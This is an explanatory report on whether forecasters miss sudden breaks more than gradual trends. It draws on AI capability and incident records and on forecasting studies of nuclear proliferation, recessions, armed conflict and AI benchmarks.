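# Forecasting Sudden Breaks and Gradual Trends in AI Capabilities and Incidents

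## What counts as a sudden change, and what the records are

In forecasting, a break is the point where a series of measurements shifts from one trend to another. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) look for breaks in two kinds of data. Capability data measure how well successive AI systems do on tests. Incident data count events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and some collections also rate how much harm each incident did.

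Experts may miss sudden shifts more often than gradual ones. Testing this hypothesis means answering three questions. Do forecasters do worse on breaks than on trends that continue? Can researchers identify breaks in the data reliably enough to score forecasts against them? Does the severity of AI incidents behave differently from their frequency, for instance by jumping while the number of incidents grows slowly?

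### Five patterns

People use "sudden" for several patterns that look quite different in a series of numbers. The five invented series below each have eight yearly values, and the first four are the same in all of them.

| Pattern | Values in years 1 to 8 |
|---|---|
| Steady trend | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 |
| Jump | 10, 12, 14, 16, 28, 30, 32, 34 |
| Change in growth rate | 10, 12, 14, 16, 21, 26, 31, 36 |
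| Change in scatter | 10, 12, 14, 16, 13, 25, 17, 29 |
| Single outlier | 10, 12, 14, 16, 28, 20, 22, 24 |

A regime is a period in which the data follow one trend with a constant amount of scatter around it. The steady series stays in one regime for all eight years. The series with a jump, a change in growth rate or a change in scatter each have a break between year four and year five. The series with an outlier has no break, because the same regime continues after the one extreme value.

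Each pattern causes a different kind of forecasting error. Suppose a forecaster has seen four values and extends the line to predict 18, 20, 22 and 24 for years five to eight. After a jump, her forecast is 10 too low every year. After a change in growth rate, her error starts at 3 and reaches 12 by year eight. When only the scatter changes, her line is still the best single guess, but the values now miss it by 5 in either direction, so any range she drew around it is far too narrow. An outlier makes her forecast wrong for only one year.

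At the time, though, the analyst may not know which pattern she is seeing. In year five the value is 28 for both the jump and the outlier, so no method can tell them apart from that value alone. They differ in year six, when the value is 30 after the jump and 20 after the outlier. The time between a break and a method's report of it is the detection delay. An analyst who announces a jump in year five, without waiting for the next value, risks a false alarm, which is a reported break where none occurred. Real measurements also scatter from the start, so a 21 where the trend implied 18 can be mistaken for noise for quite a while.

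### Linear and logarithmic scales

Steady growth can look sudden too. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. On a linear scale, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, its curve stays near the bottom of the chart for most of the decade. After six years the value is 64, about 6% of the final value. The tenth year alone adds 512, half the final value, which can make it look as if something happened near the end.

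A quantity that doubles every year, reaching 64 in year six and 1,024 in year ten, has no sudden change in its trend. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling takes up the same height, so the ten years form a straight line. A forecaster in year six who kept adding the latest yearly gain of 32 would expect 192 in year ten and fall short by 832, while one who kept doubling would have no error. Both would have the same six years of data, so the first forecaster's error comes entirely from choosing the wrong trend.

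The choice of scale can also make steady growth look like a slowdown. A quantity that grows by the same amount every year follows a straight line on a linear scale but flattens on a logarithmic one. So "sudden" only has meaning relative to a stated trend and scale. A change is sudden if, on that scale, the new values lie further from the trend than its ordinary scatter would explain.

### Scoring a probability forecast

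A probability forecast assigns a number to a stated event, such as a 70% chance that some model will pass a given test before the end of next year. A single forecast can hardly be right or wrong, but a large set of them can be checked for calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, out of 100 events to which she gave a 70% chance, about 70 happen.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is calculated separately for each forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

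Both measures are less informative when breaks are rare. Suppose the break rate, the probability that a break occurs in a given year, is 5%, and a forecaster says 5% every year for twenty years, one of which contains a break. She is perfectly calibrated. She scores 0.0025 in each of the nineteen quiet years and 0.9025 in the year of the break, which is close to the worst possible score. Her average is 0.0475, and a rival who said 0% every year averages 0.05, so the averages barely distinguish a forecaster who allowed for a break from one who ruled it out. A critic who looks only at the year of the break will find that she failed badly, although she could not have given a better probability without knowing more. A fair test of the hypothesis has to include the years in which a break was possible but did not occur.

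### Records of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model one score for general capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, calculates the scores from results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The index used 41 benchmarks as of June 2026. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards and developers' own reports. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch AI combines the results using item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

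Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) at 150. The scale is designed to be linear, so a ten-point gain should mean the same advance at 100 as at 140. Ratios between scores have no meaning, so the scores don't support calling GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Old scores can shift slightly when new results come in, because the statistical model fits all the data together.

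Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 covers about 230 models released since the start of 2023. Epoch fits trends to two frontiers within it, one of 10 ordinary models and one of 13 reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. A search for breaks at the frontier therefore has only 23 data points. Newer models have appeared since the table was made. Zvi's newsletter *AI #195*, from November 2026, put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index.

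Whether a model counts as a sudden change depends on the trend it is compared with. OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model in the table, in December 2024, and its score is 142.7. The line that Epoch AI fits to models without reasoning rises 6 points a year and implies a score of about 134 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval from roughly 129 to 139. o1 is about 9 points above that line and outside the interval. The line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year and implies about 141, which makes o1 an ordinary release. Both lines were fitted later, and the steeper one uses o1's own score, so the comparison doesn't show what a forecaster could have known in 2024.

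METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length, and the length at which the model succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, taken from the same curve, is much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary summary of METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours for 50% and about 70 minutes for 80%. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon is 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

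METR's series is also short and has gaps. METR adds new measurements to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from time to time, and some models never appear there. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR moved to its current set of tasks, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had earlier values and left out the rest, partly because some older models were no longer available. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already describes the new tasks as nearly saturated. The best models complete almost all of them, so longer tasks are needed to tell stronger models apart.

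The same progress can look gradual or sudden depending on the scale, as it can with the two capability records. When the ECI was new, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, a frontier rising by a steady 14 points a year would multiply the time horizon by about seven each year. That progress would be a straight line on a chart of the ECI, but would curve steeply upward on a chart of the time horizon in plain hours.

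### Records of incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in 2020, is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Members of the public and specialists submit reports, mostly from the news media, and human editors check that each one meets a threshold for AI involvement. The database held roughly 1,500 incidents on 10 June 2026, judging by the 1,498 in a derived data set that *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses.

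The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Until 2022, the yearly number had stayed below 100. Each record adds one to the total, whether it describes a fatal accident or a faked video of Ukraine's president surrendering. The total can go up because AI did more harm, because more people used it, or because reporters and submitters paid more attention. Separating these causes would take a measure of exposure, which is the amount of AI use in which incidents could occur, such as miles driven for self-driving cars. Dividing the count by exposure gives a rate.

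The yearly counts are also not final. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which presents the AIID series for 2012 to 2024, warns that the database keeps updating past years, so two downloads of the series may give different counts for the same year. It also warns that the series probably leaves out many incidents because it relies on media reports.

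The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). AIM uses an automated system to gather incidents from news sources in many languages, rather than relying on submissions and editors. Stanford HAI reports that AIM peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month moving average of 326. That average amounts to about 3,900 incidents a year, nearly eleven times the AIID's figure for 2025. Much of that gap must come from the method of collection, so splicing the two series together or comparing their levels would be a mistake. Taken alone, the January peak, like year five of the invented series, could be an outlier, the start of a new regime, or one more step on a rising trend.

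Neither count measures how severe the incidents were. The main source for severity is the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which adds ratings to the AIID's records and so is limited to what those records contain. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the first version, which Mylius built as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, summarises the reports on an incident and identifies the harms. In a second request, the model rates the severity of each harm. This request includes only the structured list of harms, because Mylius had found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong ratings.

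The first version covered ten categories of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and privacy infringement. MIT now describes a scale with 13 categories and credits the classification to a system from Arcola AI, but the June 2026 export still has ten categories. Giudici and colleagues explain that each incident in the export gets three ratings from 0 to 5 in every category, for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description.

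The scale is ordinal, so the numbers only rank severity. In the sample rows that Giudici and colleagues print, a 2018 case involving warehouse workers is rated 2 for direct physical harm, and another from that year involving aircraft passengers and crew is rated 4. The 4 means that the aircraft case is worse, but not that it is twice as bad. The step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 3 to 4, so an average rating has no clear meaning. The ECI, by contrast, is intended to have equal steps. Ratings also can't be compared across categories, because Mylius does not claim that a 3 for privacy matches a 3 for physical harm.

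The ratings are also rough. In early spot checks, Mylius found that around 20% of incidents may have had a severity rating that differed from a human's by 1 or 2 points, on a scale that ends at 5. MIT has since described the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two human experts, but the supporting article has not yet been published. Errors of 1 or 2 points matter most at the top of the scale, where there are few records. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1, and only 10 are rated 5.

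## How well forecasters have done on sudden and on gradual change

### The outcome-selection trap

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 100 events, and ten of them happen. Her Brier score is 0.81 for each event that happened and 0.01 for each that did not, which averages 0.09 over all 100. A critic who looks only at the ten that happened will conclude that she missed every one, although she knew no more about them than about the other ninety.

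Sudden shifts are usually rare, so even good forecasters will have given low probabilities to most of the sudden shifts that happened. Experts will therefore have "missed" most of the events on a list of past sudden shifts, whether or not they are worse at forecasting sudden change than gradual change, which is the outcome-selection trap.

A more skilled forecaster can face the same criticism. Suppose a rival gives a 40% chance to 20 of the events, of which eight happen, and 2.5% to the other 80, of which two happen. She is also calibrated, and her average score of 0.0675 is clearly better than 0.09. But she never gave any event more than 40%, so by the critic's standard she also missed all ten.

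Forecasts of quantities have the same problem. Suppose an economy grows by 3% in nine years out of ten and shrinks by 2% in the tenth, and nobody can tell in advance which year it will shrink. Average growth is 2.5%, so a forecaster who wants to be right on average predicts 2.5% every year. Her forecast is 4.5 points too high in the recession and half a point too low in every other year, so the errors cancel over the decade.

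*Systematic Errors in Growth Expectations over the Business Cycle* (Dovern and Jannsen, 2017) describes earlier research which found that the US Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of economic growth were too high in recessions and too low in expansions. The errors offset each other when researchers combined the two periods. The International Monetary Fund's growth forecasts were also significantly too high in recessions and crises, but had no substantial bias otherwise, according to *IMF Forecasts Evaluation 2014* (2014).

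### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison starts from questions that researchers fix before anyone knows the answers, and it scores all of them.

Average Brier scores are still not comparable between different kinds of question, because rare events produce low scores almost automatically. If a share p of events happens, a forecaster who always states that base rate averages p × (1 − p). That is 0.24 for events that happen 40% of the time and about 0.01 for events that happen 1% of the time. A better measure sets the forecaster against the base-rate forecast on the same questions:

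skill = 1 − (forecaster's average Brier score ÷ base-rate forecast's average Brier score)

A skill of 0 means that a forecaster did no better than the base rate, and 1 is perfect. The forecaster who gave the base rate of 10% a hundred times has a skill of 0, and her rival has a skill of 0.25.

Judging forecasts of sudden breaks requires counting both hits and false alarms. A forecaster who predicts a break every year will catch every break, and one who never predicts a break will never raise a false alarm, but neither is useful.

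To test whether experts do worse on sudden change, researchers would also have to separate breaks from trends without looking at the forecasts. They could take 50 data series and calculate, for each one, the range next year's value should fall in if the current trend continues. Forecasters would give the probability that the value falls outside the range, and their best guess of the value if it falls inside. Researchers could then check whether the probabilities are more accurate than the break rate, and whether the best guesses are more accurate than a simple extrapolation of the trend. If experts do worse on sudden change, they should improve less on the break rate than on the extrapolation. Existing studies meet some of these requirements.

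### Nuclear weapons and borders

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports an unusually long test. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The last outcomes were not known until 2022.

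The researchers chose variables that change slowly and rarely, but when a change comes, it is a sudden break for that country. Nuclear status changed three times in the whole period, when India and Pakistan held nuclear tests in 1998 and North Korea held one in 2006. The table gives average Brier scores across all forecasters.

| Questions | Years ahead | Share that happened | Base-rate forecast | Forecasters |
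|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Forecasters beat the base rate in five of the six rows, even though Tetlock and colleagues calculated the base rate from the outcomes, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. At 25 years, the score for borders is more than twice the score for nuclear status, but some of that difference comes from the higher base rate for borders. The rounded scores give a skill of about 0.3 for nuclear status and 0.12 for borders.

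Forecasters could also tell likely changes from unlikely ones. In 25-year forecasts, specialists in nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 72% to the changes of nuclear status that happened and 9% to those that did not. Specialists in borders and secession distinguished less well, with averages of 37% and 14%, and were no more accurate than the other forecasters.

If a forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of change, the nuclear specialists predicted 51 of the 69 changes that occurred, and the border specialists predicted 56 of 152. Both groups raised false alarms in about 2% of the cases without change. The border specialists missed far more changes because they had less information, not because they were more cautious about false alarms.

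These counts are of forecasts, many of them about the same event, and three changes of nuclear status are too few to support a general law about foresight. The researchers also chose questions meant to be neither trivial nor hopeless, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Even so, the results rule out the strongest form of the claim, because experts can foresee some breaks, even decades ahead, when a country has a weapons programme and an obvious reason to finish it.

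The same study illustrates the outcome-selection trap. In 1997 the forecasters gave probabilities that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nobody has, and the nuclear specialists, who had thought it less likely than the others did, scored 0.01 against the others' 0.06 (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues then rescored the same forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists' score rose to 0.85 and the others' to 0.73, so a single event would have made the specialists the less accurate group.

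### Recessions

Economists have a much worse record, at least at first sight. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares growth forecasts with results in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It defines a recession as a year in which output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or 12%. In April of the year before, average private-sector forecasts from surveys by the firm Consensus Economics predicted only five of the 153 recessions.

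That figure alone isn't a fair test because it leaves out false alarms. An and colleagues counted those too, and the last column below adds the two kinds of error.

| Forecast made in | Recessions missed (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 148 | 8 | 156 |
| October, year before | 139 | 18 | 157 |
| April, same year | 69 | 27 | 96 |
| October, same year | 35 | 33 | 68 |

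Someone who had never predicted a recession would have made 153 errors. The economists made slightly more than that until the recession year had begun. Their early warnings had some value but were very few. Of the 13 recessions they predicted in April of the year before, five happened, which is three times the base rate. By October of the year itself they predicted 151 recessions, against an actual 153, but by then there was little left to forecast.

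The economists may well have thought recessions possible. They published growth figures without probabilities, and an economist who sees a 30% chance of a recession will usually still publish a positive number. A set of such figures can miss nearly every recession even if the probabilities behind them were reasonable. Economists did no better at forecasting booms. An and colleagues found that forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low in December of a boom year, so optimism alone doesn't explain the misses.

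An and colleagues' most useful test doesn't select by outcome. It checks whether one revision of a forecast predicts the next, which should not happen if forecasters take in news fully. Over all years, a cut of one point between October and April was followed on average by a further cut of 0.35 points by the following October, so forecasters were too slow to take in news. When they looked at recession years separately, they could not distinguish this carry-over from zero. On this measure, at least, forecasters are not especially slow when change is sudden.

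### Outbreaks of violence

Armed conflict is the clearest example of how much the base rate matters. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, used monthly data on deaths from armed conflict in about 190 countries. The chance that violence will resume in a given month is close to 40% just after a conflict has ended, about 0.5% after two years, and around 0.2% after ten. Almost 90% of outbreaks occur within two years of the last conflict.

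A relapse into conflict continues a pattern of recurring violence, while an outbreak after ten years of peace starts a new pattern. Suppose a warning system catches every relapse and every new outbreak, and gives false alarms in 1% of the months that stay peaceful. In 1,000 country-months just after a conflict, it would give 400 correct warnings and six false ones. In 1,000 country-months after ten years of peace, it would give two correct warnings and about ten false ones, so most of its warnings would be wrong even though its error rate was the same.

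Raw Brier scores would hide all this. The base-rate forecast scores 0.24 just after a conflict and 0.002 after ten years, which makes new conflicts look much easier to forecast. Anyone who looked only at the new outbreaks would conclude the opposite, because a 0.2% forecast is almost totally wrong whenever a conflict breaks out.

Outbreaks of conflict after long peace are hard to predict because they are rare, and Mueller and Rauh call them the "hard problem". They report that a model can still forecast such cases if it combines a country's history of conflict with the topics in more than four million newspaper articles. The history provides most of the predictive power in countries with recent violence, and the news becomes useful where there is no such history.

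### Forecasts of AI benchmarks

Complaints that experts failed to foresee AI progress are often based on a 2021 contest. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) to predict the best AI scores on two tests by June 2022. The tests were MATH, which consists of problems from competitions for strong high-school students, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

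The best model scored about 7% on MATH when the test appeared in January 2021. The superforecasters expected the top score to rise to about 13% and thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely, but it reached 50%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than they did. On MMLU, the superforecasters expected a rise from 44% to 57%, but the top score reached 68%.

He did much better a year later. In mid-2022 he published probability distributions for July 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both fairly close to the middle. With only two questions in each round, this is weak evidence that he learned, but it suggests that forecasts need not always miss by as much as his did in 2021.

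Machine learning experts surveyed by AI Impacts, a research group, have predicted some advances too early and others too late. According to Planned Obsolescence, the 2016 survey was reasonably well calibrated overall, though language tasks arrived earlier than the experts predicted and robotics and game playing later. The 2022 survey's forecasts were less accurate. Within months, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could write a high-school history essay, which the experts had expected to be years away.

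### The existential-risk tournament

A larger set of questions comes from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, for which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Hadshar (2023) explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later.

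By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
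| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The table shows low probabilities for things that happened, which is the pattern the trap produces. The questions were fixed in advance, which helps, and all four errors are in the same direction. But the errors are not independent. Language models improved faster than the forecasters expected, and that alone could explain most of the table.

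The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting faster change than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

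Overall, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual but showed no advantage over extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. Such questions favor a rule that never predicts a break. Comparing the rules and the forecasters on the AI questions alone would be more informative.

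### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments to the public, asked 421 people to forecast the best AI results of 2025, and Epoch AI reviewed their answers. The AI Digest had recruited the respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter. They were inclined to expect fast progress, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
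|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% (later 71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (later 24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 represents human expert performance. The figures in brackets include OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model whose results came out while the survey was open.

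The median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and 20 points too low on Cybench. On OSWorld, forecasters expected a large rise, from 24.5% to 60% in a year, but the median was still too low. The error was about 6 points against the original result of 66.3%, and about 13 points after Epoch AI revised that result up.

The FrontierMath results make the forecasters look slightly better than they were. The benchmark's most abrupt jump, from 2% to 24% with a single model, came before the survey closed, so some respondents could start from the new level. Their accuracy shows that people can forecast well after a jump, which is a different skill from forecasting the jump itself.

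Forecasts of outcomes other than benchmark scores were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Some of the respondents with the highest forecasts had wrongly predicted a surge of public concern over jobs and safety.

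The survey also asked whether OpenAI's ratings of dangerous capabilities would rise. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, about what a respondent would get by answering 50% each time. Ratings rise in steps, but the underlying capability may have risen smoothly until it crossed OpenAI's threshold, so failing to predict a higher rating may have little to do with sudden change.

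### Missed breaks and underestimated trends

The AI results mix two errors that should be separated. A forecaster can know the trend but fail to foresee a break in it, or she can misjudge a trend that continues. In the second case, if a quantity doubles every year and she expects it to grow by 50% a year, her forecast will be 25% too low after one year and 58% too low after three. The result may astonish her even though the trend hasn't changed.

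Extrapolating from the data available on the day of a forecast can help to show whether the forecaster misjudged the trend or the trend broke. If the extrapolation comes close to the result and the forecast doesn't, the forecaster misjudged the trend. If both miss, the trend may have broken, or the extrapolation may have used the wrong scale.

Forecasters appear to have misjudged a trend on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave and found that many had simply expected the test to be hard instead of extrapolating from earlier scores. Others had assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high cybersecurity scores, an assumption about reporting rather than capability.

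The 2022 rise in MATH scores is a better candidate for a break. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the test, reported that accuracy was increasing very slowly as models grew and warned that size alone would not bring substantial progress. Extrapolating that relationship would have missed the rise, as the superforecasters did. The MMLU case is less clear. GPT-3 alone had already raised scores from near chance, about 25%, to 44%, so the later rise to 68% may have continued a steep trend that forecasters expected to flatten.

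Many respondents underestimated AI revenue for 2025, both because the survey gave them a partly outdated starting figure and because revenue grew faster than they expected. The survey's figure was $4.7 billion, while Epoch AI estimates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. These respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the higher figure, but it grew about 4.8-fold. This was a change in growth rate if revenue had really been doubling or tripling in earlier years, or another misjudged trend if respondents were wrong about the earlier growth.

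### How far the claim survives

Experts miss most sudden shifts, as the recession forecasts show. This is weak evidence that they forecast badly, because even perfectly calibrated forecasters would miss most events that rarely look likely beforehand.

The evidence is mixed on whether experts have less skill at forecasting breaks than trends, relative to a sensible baseline. Economists' recession forecasts offer some support for this gap, since a year ahead they were no better than never predicting a recession. The nuclear forecasts suggest otherwise, because specialists anticipated rare changes over decades. Skill seems to depend on how much warning a break gives, and suddenness is a poor guide to that. However, neither study measures the same experts' skill on gradual change against a comparable baseline.

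Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 underestimated AI progress on language and mathematics benchmarks, and by 2025 a group that expected fast progress was close on several of them. Some of the remaining errors came from misjudged trends, and some forecasters predicted surges that did not happen. None of the AI studies sorted its questions into breaks and continuing trends before scoring them, so they do not test whether forecasters predict one better than the other. The studies also include no scored forecasts of the number or severity of AI incidents.

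## Why sudden changes are missed

Forecasters can miss a break because they reason badly, or because the evidence available beforehand gives them no good reason to expect one. The two cases look the same afterwards. Psychologists have run controlled experiments on one kind of bad reasoning, in which people misjudge how common breaks are and how clearly the data would reveal them. The other explanations for missed breaks rest on arithmetic, on the reasons forecasters gave for their own forecasts, or on argument alone.

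### Noise is often the better explanation

Suppose an analyst records each year whether a measurement is "high", meaning clearly above its trend. Ordinary scatter makes 25% of values high before a jump, and 75% are high after it. The series has a 5% chance of jumping each year, and the jump is permanent. If the first value she sees is high, has the series jumped?

The answer comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, and can be worked out by counting cases. If 6,400 such series all start in the old regime, 320 of them jump in the first year and 6,080 don't. A high value appears in 240 of the 320 and in 1,520 of the 6,080. Of the 1,760 series with a high value, only 240, or about 14%, have jumped. The share is this low because series that haven't jumped still outnumber those that have by 19 to 1, while high values are only three times as common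 after a jump.

The analyst can repeat the count for the remaining series. In the second year, 5% of the 1,520 series still in the old regime jump, which leaves 316 series in the new regime and 1,444 in the old. Another high value appears in 237 of the series in the new regime and 361 of those in the old.

| High values in a row | Series that have jumped | Series that have not | Probability of a jump |
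|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 1,520 | 14% |
| 2 | 237 | 361 | 40% |
| 3 | 191 | 86 | 69% |
| 4 | 147 | 20 | 88% |

A jump becomes a more likely explanation than noise only after two more high values, so with so little evidence, an analyst is right to wait for the third value before announcing one. With yearly data, this delays detection by two years if the jump came in the first value.

The delay in recognizing a jump depends heavily on the break rate. At 20% a year, two high values in a row are enough to make it more likely than not that a jump has occurred, while at 1% a year it takes four.

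The analyst should still not ignore the first high value. It raises the probability of a jump from 5% to 14%, which may be enough to act on. If missing a jump is ten times as bad as a false alarm, she should act whenever the probability is above about 9%.

### Misjudging how common and how clear breaks are

Massey and Wu (2005) tested how people handle this problem with a game in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. A computer drew balls from a bin that held mostly red ones. Before any draw, it might switch without warning to a bin that held mostly blue ones, and it never switched back. Participants knew the contents of both bins and the probability of a switch. After each of ten balls, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more money for more accurate estimates.

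Massey and Wu combined four switch probabilities (2%, 5%, 10% and 20% per draw) with three mixtures of balls. In the noisiest mixture, one bin was 60% red and the other 60% blue, so a single ball was weak evidence of which bin it came from. The proportions were 75% in the middle mixture and 90% in the clearest. The analyst's problem above corresponds to the middle mixture with a switch probability of 5%.

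In the first experiment, 40 people typically raised their probability by 8 points after a blue ball, when Bayes' rule called for 16. They reacted too little in 11 of the 12 conditions, which looks like a general bias towards underreaction. The shortfall in points was largest where switches were most common and the bins most distinct, with a rise of 12 points instead of 23. Where switches were rarest and the bins most alike, the rise was 2 points instead of 6. That shortfall was no smaller as a share of the correct revision, so these averages don't clearly show where people underreacted most.

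Massey and Wu estimated which switch probabilities would best explain participants' answers. Participants behaved as if a 2% chance of a switch were about 3.4% and a 20% chance were 10%. They noticed that the conditions differed but adjusted far too little.

Massey and Wu ran a second experiment to check whether the pattern came just from errors near the ends of the probability scale, where a mistake can go in only one direction. They chose sequences of balls for which the right answer was always fairly close to 50%, and the pattern remained.

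The clearest evidence against a general bias comes from the third experiment, in which 50 students simply predicted the colour of the next ball. Someone following Bayes' rule would start predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. Participants waited until the probability of a switch was 90% on average when switches were common and the bins distinct, but predicted blue at only 11% when switches were rare and the bins similar. Overall, they changed their predictions 42% more often than Bayes' rule required.

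These participants demanded too much evidence in one setting and far too little in another, so a general bias towards underreaction doesn't explain their errors. Massey and Wu call the underlying error "system neglect", meaning that people respond mainly to the latest data and too little to the process that produced them. People who respond similarly in every setting react too weakly where breaks are common and signals are clear, and too strongly where breaks are rare and signals are noisy.

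Wang, Wu and Wu found the same pattern in a later experiment with the same task, reported in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*. Their 30 participants treated a 1% switch probability like 3.7% and a 10% probability like 6.5%, which shrank a tenfold difference to less than twofold.

The cause of this pattern is less certain. According to the journal's assessment, participants may instead have pulled each stated probability towards the average of those in the experiment. Doing this is reasonable when estimating the break rate from little data, but it is an error when the rate is already known.

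Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to detect change*, found that average performance improved with experience, but hardly at all in some of their 12 environments. They attribute the difference partly to how consistent the feedback was.

Financial markets also provide evidence against a one-way bias. *A model of investor sentiment* (Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny, 1998) describes earlier findings that share prices react too little to single announcements, such as a company's earnings, and too much to a run of good or bad news.

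System neglect is a real error in experts' forecasts, but it doesn't always cause missed breaks. When breaks in a series are rare and the data are noisy, the experiments suggest that forecasters will raise too many false alarms. One AI example fits the idea that people can overreact to a surprise. In the survey about 2025, the median forecast for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was too low before OpenAI announced o3's result. Epoch AI reports that the median among later respondents was about 10% too high. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one benchmark whose true break rate is unknown.

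### Extrapolating from a single regime

Real forecasters have a harder task than Massey and Wu's participants because nobody tells them the break rate. They often have to estimate it from data that contain no breaks. The probability of eight years without a break is 92% if the break rate is 1% a year, and 43% if it is 10%. Even twenty years without a break would not rule out a rate of 10%. Data from one regime also don't show how large a break would be.

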